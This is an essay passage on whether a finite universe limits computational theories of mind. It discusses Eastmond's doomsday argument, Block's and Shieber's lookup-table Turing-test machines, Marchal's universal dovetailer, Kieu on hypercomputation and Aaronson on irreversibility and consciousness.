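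In all three rows of the table, a connected mind has finite memory at every moment, and a mind with a fixed amount of memory could not keep entering new states forever. Which row is correct matters only for whether memory could keep growing, and the most promising case for growth is weakening dark energy. Present evidence gives us somewhat more reason to take this case seriously than we had before 2025, but it doesn't make endless experience likely.

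### Can we rule out an endless life by reasoning alone?

In *The Doomsday Argument, Consciousness and Many Worlds*, John Eastmond thinks we don't need astronomy to know that nobody could have infinitely many conscious moments. Eastmond adapts the doomsday argument, an attempt to predict how long humanity will last from how many people have lived so far.

If your life contains N conscious moments and you have no evidence about which one you are at, you should give each a probability of 1/N. Learning which moment it is then gives you log2(N) bits of information, which is about 10 bits for a life of a thousand moments and about 20 for a life of a million.

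This makes long lives seem less likely. The probability of finding yourself at your seventh moment is 1/10 in a life of ten moments and 1/1,000 in a life of a thousand, so finding yourself there favours the shorter life by a hundred to one. The probability falls towards zero as lives get longer, so finding yourself at any particular moment seems to count overwhelmingly against an infinite life.

Eastmond goes further and claims that an infinite life is contradictory. Learning your position in it would have to give you infinitely many bits of information. But there are more infinite strings of bits than moments, even in an endless life, so the strings can't match the moments one to one. Eastmond then argues that if a program can produce a finite series of conscious moments, we can make the series endless by resetting the computer's memory and rerunning the program forever. Since an endless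 series is supposedly impossible, Eastmond concludes that no computer following fixed rules could be conscious.

Someone who thinks computers can be conscious could reply that the repeated program produces only finitely many different experiences. Eastmond answers that the computer gives off heat, so its surroundings are different every time and each moment is unique. This answer works only if we count moments by the state of the whole world, but on the computational theory that state doesn't determine how a moment feels.

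The argument has a more basic problem, which Eastmond recognises but interprets differently. We can't give infinitely many moments the same probability, because probabilities have to add up to one. These would add up to zero if each were zero, and to infinity if each were above zero, however small.

Eastmond takes this as a reason to reject infinite lives, but it is more reasonable to reject the assumption that all the moments must be equally likely. Nobody can pick a whole number at random with an equal chance of each, but this doesn't show that there are only finitely many whole numbers. We could give the moments unequal probabilities, such as 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, though it's hard to see why someone should expect to be near the start. Or we could accept that there is no right probability. Eastmond quotes Einstein's response to a similar puzzle, "after the fact, one should not ask for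 probabilities", but thinks this would rule out too much ordinary reasoning.

The comparison between finite lives is also disputed. A person with a thousand moments has a hundred times as many chances to be wondering about this as a person with ten. If we count that in favour of the longer life, it exactly cancels the hundred-to-one advantage of the shorter one. Eastmond accepts this cancellation for ordinary starting probabilities and avoids it only by using special ones that give a life of N moments a weight of 1/N. Those weights don't add up to a finite total either.

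Being a finite time into your life is not, by itself, evidence that it will end. Every moment of an endless life comes a finite time after its beginning, just as every whole number is finite. If an immortal used Eastmond's argument at each moment to conclude that their life must end, they would be wrong every time.

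## What would a finite universe change for computational theories of mind?

Eastmond tried to rule out conscious computers without using astronomy, but several other arguments about computation and the mind depend on how large the universe is or how long it will last.

### A machine that looks up its answers

In the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, describes a machine that could pass an hour-long test without thinking at all. Before the test, a team of programmers lists every conversation that two people could type in an hour and in which one of them always replies sensibly. The list is enormous but finite, because there are only so many things anybody can type in an hour. The machine then uses the list as follows:

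1. The judge types a sentence, A.
2. The machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its next sentence, B.
3. The judge types C. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B, C, picks one and types its fourth sentence, and so on.

The programmers might give the machine a consistent personality by storing the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would make. The machine could then reply sensibly to anything, but it would have "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking in advance. Block concludes that intelligence, meaning the possession of thought or reason, depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour.

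The argument is an objection to defining intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone types. It doesn't directly threaten the computational theory of mind. On that theory, a mind depends on the right computation, and searching a list is a different computation from the one in Aunt Bertha's head.

The list would be too long to store in a universe with constant dark energy. Block cites an estimate that English has about 10^30 grammatical sentences of 20 words, and supposes that 10^15 of them make sense. If an hour's conversation has 100 such sentences, there are (10^15)^100 = 10^1500 possible conversations. The programmers could save space by storing only one reply to each thing the judge might say. The number of conversations would then depend only on the judge's 50 sentences, which gives (10^15)^50 = 10^750. But a civilisation in such a universe could store only about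 10^120 bits, and the list would have that many entries by the judge's eighth sentence.

Each entry would also need to store the timing of every character, as well as the words. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, points out that Aunt Bertha would take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702, so answering both questions equally fast would reveal that the respondent was a machine.

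### Why the table wouldn't fit in the universe

The computer scientist Stuart Shieber calculated the longest conversation that any such table could cover. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, starts with very generous assumptions about storage:

1. Suppose a machine could store one bit in every cube about 10^-35 metres across, below which physicists expect any attempt to store information to create a black hole. A cubic metre would then hold 10^105 bits.
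2. The part of the universe that could have affected us since the Big Bang has a volume of less than 10^79 cubic metres, so it could hold at most 10^184 bits. To be safe, increase this to 10^200.
3. English text carries about one bit of information per character, because we can often guess the next letter. Each extra character therefore roughly doubles the number of likely conversations.
4. Doubling about 670 times is enough to pass 10^200. That many characters make about 140 words, which people can say in well under a minute.

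Because the table doubles with every character, a larger universe would hardly help the machine. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, repeats the calculation with slightly different figures and gets a limit of 37 seconds. If the universe were ten times as old, and so ten times as wide, the machine could last only another 0.6 seconds. Shieber (2006), in *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*, mentions a more realistic capacity of 10^120 bits, which would lower the limit to about 24 seconds.

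A machine as wide as the universe would also be useless, because its answers would take billions of years to arrive. Shieber finds that requiring every signal to arrive before the test ends lowers the limit to 27 seconds, or 18 if storage depends on a region's surface area instead of its volume. These figures no longer depend on the size of the universe, because even if infinite space were full of memory chips, the machine couldn't consult the distant ones in time. A machine with a radius of one mile and a terabit of storage in every cubic centimetre would last less than six seconds in the test. Shieber's summary, *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), puts the limit at "no more than a few seconds".

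Leaving all but one in a million conversations out of the table would shrink it only as much as making each conversation about 20 characters, or just over a second of talk, shorter, and the machine would fail almost every test. Shieber compares testing a machine to throwing darts at random at a board that is partly red. If three-quarters of the darts hit red, the board is probably more than half red, and throwing more darts makes us more confident. Similarly, a machine that could handle only half of all possible conversations would have at most about a 1 in 500 chance of passing at least three-quarters of 100 random tests. With 1,000 tests, the chance is about 1 in 10^27.

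Real judges don't choose their questions at random, though. If they tend to ask the same things, a much smaller table could cover most of their questions. Block suggests combining a few stored conversations with simple tricks, and notes that people in long tests also get bored and reply badly. The programmers could also restrict everyone to Basic English, which has 850 words. But even if this halved the information in each word, the conversation could last only twice as long with a table of the same size.

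### Does an impossible machine refute a definition?

Shieber accepts that the machine is conceptually possible. That is enough for Block's argument, which is about what intelligence is, because a definition has to work in every possible case. If somebody defined a square as a shape with four equal sides, a rhombus a trillion light years across would refute the definition, even if nobody could draw one. Pruss (2024) makes the same point about a machine that stores every answer a particular woman would give. Its memory would have to be larger than the universe, but the argument doesn't require anyone to build it.

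The size of the universe does matter if we use the Turing test as evidence. McDermott quotes Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot's view that Turing claimed only that, in the actual world, machines that do well in the test think. This restriction makes a large difference, though McDermott doesn't see what it is. Someone who wants to know whether a particular machine is using a lookup table can rule that out after a minute of varied conversation, whatever would be true in a universe with different physics. So Block can be right about the definition and Shieber about the evidence. Shieber adds that ruling out a lookup table doesn't prove that passing the test is sufficient for intelligence, since there could be other objections.

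Block also suggests that the table might be physically possible, because if matter were infinitely divisible, a tape the size of a human head could store any amount of text. But quantum mechanics prevents this for the same reason that it limits a tape of ever-shrinking cells.

McDermott has a more fundamental objection, which is that the table might be intelligent. Suppose scientists wrote a program that accurately modelled a person's mind. Another program could then convert it automatically into a table, without anybody thinking up the replies. McDermott argues that we should allow the table whatever mental states we would allow the original program. This is doubtful on the computational theory, because a conversion that preserves a program's answers can remove the steps that produced them. If we filled the table by running the model through every conversation, any thinking or experience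 would have happened then, not when the machine looked up the results. (*Behaviorism and psychologism* takes a different view from both, and argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour is enough to show that it isn't intelligent.)

A table can cover only conversations up to some maximum length, but people are limited too, since they die and have finite memories. Block imagines that human memory can record no more than 200 years of conversation. A machine could then store conversations that loop back to their beginnings after 1,000 years, and repeat them forever. An immortal person with a 200-year memory would never notice, but someone with a much larger memory would find the machine unbearably repetitive, and the immortal person repetitive too.

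### A program that runs every program

Bruno Marchal claims that if the computational theory of mind is true, the laws of physics aren't fundamental and must follow from facts about computation. *The Origin of Physical Laws and Sensations* (Marchal, 2004) makes three assumptions. The first is that you would notice no change if a doctor replaced your brain, and anything else your experience depends on, with a sufficiently detailed digital version. The second is that all universal computers can compute the same functions, and the third is that statements of arithmetic are true or false whatever anyone thinks.

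The argument has eight steps:

1. You can survive teleportation. A machine in Brussels scans you and destroys your body, and a machine in Helsinki uses the scan to rebuild you.
2. If the second machine waits a year before rebuilding you, you don't notice the delay.
3. If machines rebuild you in both Washington and Moscow, each copy finds itself in only one city. Beforehand, you can't predict which city you will see, even though an observer can predict everything that will happen. Marchal gives each city a probability of 1/2.
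4. Delaying one of the copies doesn't change these probabilities, because neither copy can detect the delay.
5. The probabilities are also the same if the scanner leaves your original body alive and a machine builds one copy elsewhere.
6. It makes no difference if a copy wakes up in a simulated city, as long as the simulation is good enough.
7. Suppose a computer somewhere runs every possible program forever. It will produce your present state infinitely often, followed by many different continuations. What you should expect to experience next therefore depends on all of them.
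8. The computer doesn't have to exist physically.

Marchal calls the program in step seven the *universal dovetailer*. It runs the programs a little at a time rather than one after another, because some never finish and there is no general way to identify them in advance. In the first round, it runs one step of program 1. In the second, it runs another step of program 1 and the first step of program 2. In the third, it runs one more step of each of these and the first step of program 3. It eventually runs every step of every program. Your state comes up infinitely often, partly because each program has infinitely many longer versions with extra lines that do nothing.

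Suppose you are about to drop a pen. We normally use the laws of physics to predict that you will see it fall. But if the dovetailer is running, your next experience could belong to any computation that passes through your present state. According to Marchal, you should see the pen fall only if that happens in most of these computations, suitably weighted. The laws of physics would then be statistical facts about computations.

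The difficulty is finding the right weights. *UDA (Universal Dovetailer Argument)* (Marchal, 2000) gives an example with ten simulated cities, one a copy of Washington and the other nine identical copies of Moscow. On Bostrom's Unification view, the nine experiences of Moscow are a single experience, so the probability of finding yourself there seems to be 1/2 instead of 9/10. But if we applied this rule to the dovetailer, every possible next input to your brain would be equally likely, and you should expect to see random noise. We don't see noise, so Marchal concludes that either the rule or the computational theory must be wrong. He proposes giving weights to whole histories, but admits that he has never been able to define those weights.

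Marchal also argues that you are immortal from your own point of view. The dovetailer feeds every possible series of inputs into its programs, and there are more endless series than whole numbers, so the computations that continue forever from your present state vastly outnumber those that stop. He concludes that we can ignore the ones that stop. But a larger group isn't always more probable. If we toss a coin and choose the number 7 for heads and a random point between 0 and 1 for tails, we will choose 7 half the time, even though there are infinitely many other options. Until somebody finds the right way to weight the computations, we can't tell whether the dovetailer would make anyone immortal.

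### A universe too small for the dovetailer

Step seven requires a universe in which a computer can run forever. Marchal calls such a universe "sufficiently robust", and the earlier version of the argument specifies a steady-state universe or one that expands forever. Endless expansion isn't enough, because the dovetailer also needs a supply of energy that never runs out and a memory that keeps growing to store its progress on every unfinished program.

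Constant dark energy would rule this out. After n rounds, the dovetailer has started n programs and run n(n + 1)/2 steps. If each step processes at least one bit, Krauss and Starkman's limit of 1.35 × 10^120 bits would allow about 1.6 × 10^60 rounds. By then the dovetailer would have started every program up to about 200 bits long, roughly 25 characters of ordinary text. Short programs can do complicated things, so a mind might conceivably appear in one of them. But nobody's present state would appear infinitely often, and most possible continuations of it would never appear, so someone in such a universe would have no reason to base their predictions on the dovetailer.

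Youness Ayaita suggested that our universe probably contains a finite number of particles of each kind. Marchal (2007) replied in *No(-)Justification Justifies The Everything Ensemble* that this isn't true in every model of the universe. That is correct, but step seven requires both infinitely many particles and a single machine that can keep using more of them.

The distant copies of you that might exist in infinite space couldn't replace the dovetailer either. They might make your next experience uncertain in a similar way, but ordinary physics would determine how common each kind of copy was, so we would still be deriving the probabilities from physics rather than deriving physics from them.

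### The movie-graph argument

Step eight is supposed to make the size of the universe irrelevant. In the 2000 version, Marchal uses Occam's razor to argue that if computations can explain why we seem to live in a physical universe, we don't need to assume that there is one. He also offers the *movie-graph argument* as a replacement for the razor.

Imagine a conscious machine whose parts light up as they work, each one triggering others. We film the machine during an experience. Later, we disconnect its parts and project the film onto them, so that each part lights up at the same moment as before. The pattern of activity is the same, but the parts no longer affect one another and the machine isn't computing anything. If experience depended on the pattern of physical activity, the disconnected machine should have the same experience. Marchal finds this absurd. Unlike Maudlin, he concludes that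 experience belongs to the abstract computation itself. On this view, arithmetic contains every step of the dovetailer's run, just as it contains every digit of π, and no universe has to be large enough to carry it out.

In *The Amoeba's Secret*, Marchal (2023) recalls discovering the argument in 1984 and at first seeing it as a serious difficulty for the computational theory. Someone who believes that experience needs a physical basis could still see it that way.

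In a 2014 mailing-list discussion, David Nyman asked Marchal whether someone could avoid the conclusion of step seven by claiming that the universe is too small for the dovetailer. Marchal agreed that they could, and said that this was why step eight was needed. Nyman then pointed out that a universe large enough for a dovetailer might still not contain one, and asked why, in that case, we shouldn't say that experience comes only from brains and other physical machines.

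Marchal replied that this would give matter a kind of magic power to make some computations real and not others. But he conceded that step eight can't refute Nyman's suggestion. Step eight is an argument about reality, so it can at most make the alternatives look implausible.

The alternative isn't very implausible, though. On a causal account of implementation, a program running on a machine differs in an ordinary way from one that exists only in mathematics, because the machine's states cause later states. The disconnected machine differs from the original for the same reason. Its parts light up because of the projector, not because of each other, so we can deny that it has the experience and still hold that experience depends on physical causes.

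Marchal needs step eight whether or not the universe is finite, because a small universe would block step seven, and so would an infinite universe in which nobody ever built a dovetailer.

### Would a finite universe rule out hypercomputation?

*Hypercomputation* is computation that goes beyond what any Turing machine can do. If Penrose is right about human minds, they do something of this kind. Any finite series of answers could come from a stored list, so a finite universe might seem to settle whether he is right.

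Kieu (2004), in *Finiteness of the universe and computation beyond Turing computability*, argues that finiteness doesn't favour Turing machines over hypercomputers, hypothetical machines that could compute things no Turing machine can. For example, no Turing machine can compute all the digits of Ω, a number whose digits encode which programs eventually stop. In a finite universe, a hypercomputer would run out of space before it could write them all out. But an ordinary computer would also run out of space writing out the digits of π, and π still counts as computable. If we ignore physical limits when we say what Turing machines can do, we should also ignore them for hypercomputers.

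(Kieu was replying to a paper by the physicist R. Srikanth. Kieu later added that Srikanth had meant a different kind of finiteness, a limit on how many alternatives a quantum system can combine at once.)

Kieu proposed a quantum method for determining whether an equation has a solution in whole numbers, a problem that no Turing machine can solve in general. The method looks for the whole numbers that bring the two sides of the equation closest together. If the smallest possible difference is zero, the equation has a solution. Kieu argues that a finite number of quantum states is enough for any particular equation, just as any Turing machine that halts uses only a finite length of tape. If the universe couldn't supply enough states, we would have to abandon the calculation, but we wouldn't get a wrong answer.

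It isn't clear that we would know when to abandon the computation. A Turing machine that runs out of tape has visibly failed to finish, but other machines could fail without our noticing. For example, the smallest solution of x² = 61y² + 1 in positive whole numbers is x = 1,766,319,049 and y = 226,153,980. A machine that could handle only numbers up to a billion would find that the smallest difference between the two sides was above zero, and might wrongly report that there was no solution. To avoid this, it would have to know how far to search. No Turing machine can work that out for every equation, just as none can work out how much memory every program needs. Kieu says that other work shows how to find a sufficient number of states, but that method would itself have to do something no Turing machine can.

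Kieu's main point about fairness doesn't depend on this, and it also applies to minds. Neither a finite universe nor Aaronson's count of possible lives would show that Penrose was wrong. But a finite universe can make the difference between computers and hypercomputers unimportant in practice. Arbital's *Unphysically large finite computer* suggests treating finite computers too large for our universe as equivalent to hypercomputers, because we can't build either. By that standard, an hour-long lookup table is as impossible to build as a machine that computes every digit of Ω, even though we understand how the table would work.

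### Does experience need radiation that never returns?

In a 2014 talk, Aaronson suggested that a system might be conscious only if it takes part in irreversible processes. One reason is that a quantum computer could, in principle, simulate a person having a thought and then run the simulation backwards, removing every trace of the thought. It is hard to say whether anyone would have had it. Aaronson presented this as speculation about something consciousness might need, not as a complete account of consciousness.

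Human thoughts are not reversible in this way. A brain gives off heat, and some of that heat eventually leaves the Earth as infrared light. To undo a thought completely, we would have to collect all the light that carried away traces of it. We can't catch up with light that has already left, so this is impossible unless something reflects it back. Ordinary computers also give off heat, so the suggestion doesn't rule out experience in them. But it would rule out experience in an ideal reversible machine, even one that could compute forever without using up energy.

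Whether the light can escape forever depends on the universe. If dark energy is constant, light that leaves us today will eventually cross the cosmic horizon and never come back. This is true even if space is finite, as long as the distance round it is greater than the distance light can still cover. But in anti-de Sitter space, a kind of universe with negative dark energy that theorists often study, light can reach the boundary of space and bounce back in a finite time.

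A more serious problem arises if the region within our horizon has only finitely many states, because the light would eventually return along with everything else. Nothing in the region would be permanently irreversible, and on a strict version of Aaronson's suggestion nobody would be conscious. Since we are conscious, we would have to reject either the strict version or the claim about finitely many states, and rejecting the strict version seems better. We could instead require only that nobody could reverse a process for an extremely long time, but then the exact fate of the universe would no longer matter.

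There is another reason to doubt the strict version. Suppose somebody had surrounded the solar system with perfect mirrors a light year away. For nearly two years after you had a thought, everything here would happen exactly as it would without them. It is hard to believe that your headache today could depend on whether the mirrors were there. They have no effect on what your brain is doing now, just as spare memory that a computer never uses has no effect on what it computes.

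If Aaronson is right, however, endless experience may be impossible in a universe with constant dark energy. The mind would have to keep performing irreversible operations, such as erasing memories, and each one requires a minimum amount of energy. The expansion that lets the radiation escape would also limit the mind to processing about 10^120 bits.

### Which kind of finiteness does each argument need?

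These arguments depend on different senses in which the universe could be finite:

| Argument | What matters |
|---|---|
| No lookup table could pass a long Turing test (Shieber) | Whether the region that a machine can consult during the test holds finite information. Space and time could both be infinite. |
| No computer could run the dovetailer forever (a reply to Marchal) | Whether one machine's total memory or energy has a limit, or time comes to an end. |
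| Finiteness is no more of a problem for hypercomputers than for Turing machines (Kieu) | Nothing about the actual universe. The argument accepts for discussion that a machine's resources are finite. |
| Consciousness needs permanently irreversible processes (Aaronson) | Whether radiation can escape forever. Finitely many states would prevent this, but a finite reachable region would not. |

None of the four depends directly on the volume of space. If dark energy weakened towards zero, the dovetailer might have enough resources to run forever, but somebody would still have to build it. Shieber's limit would still be less than a minute.
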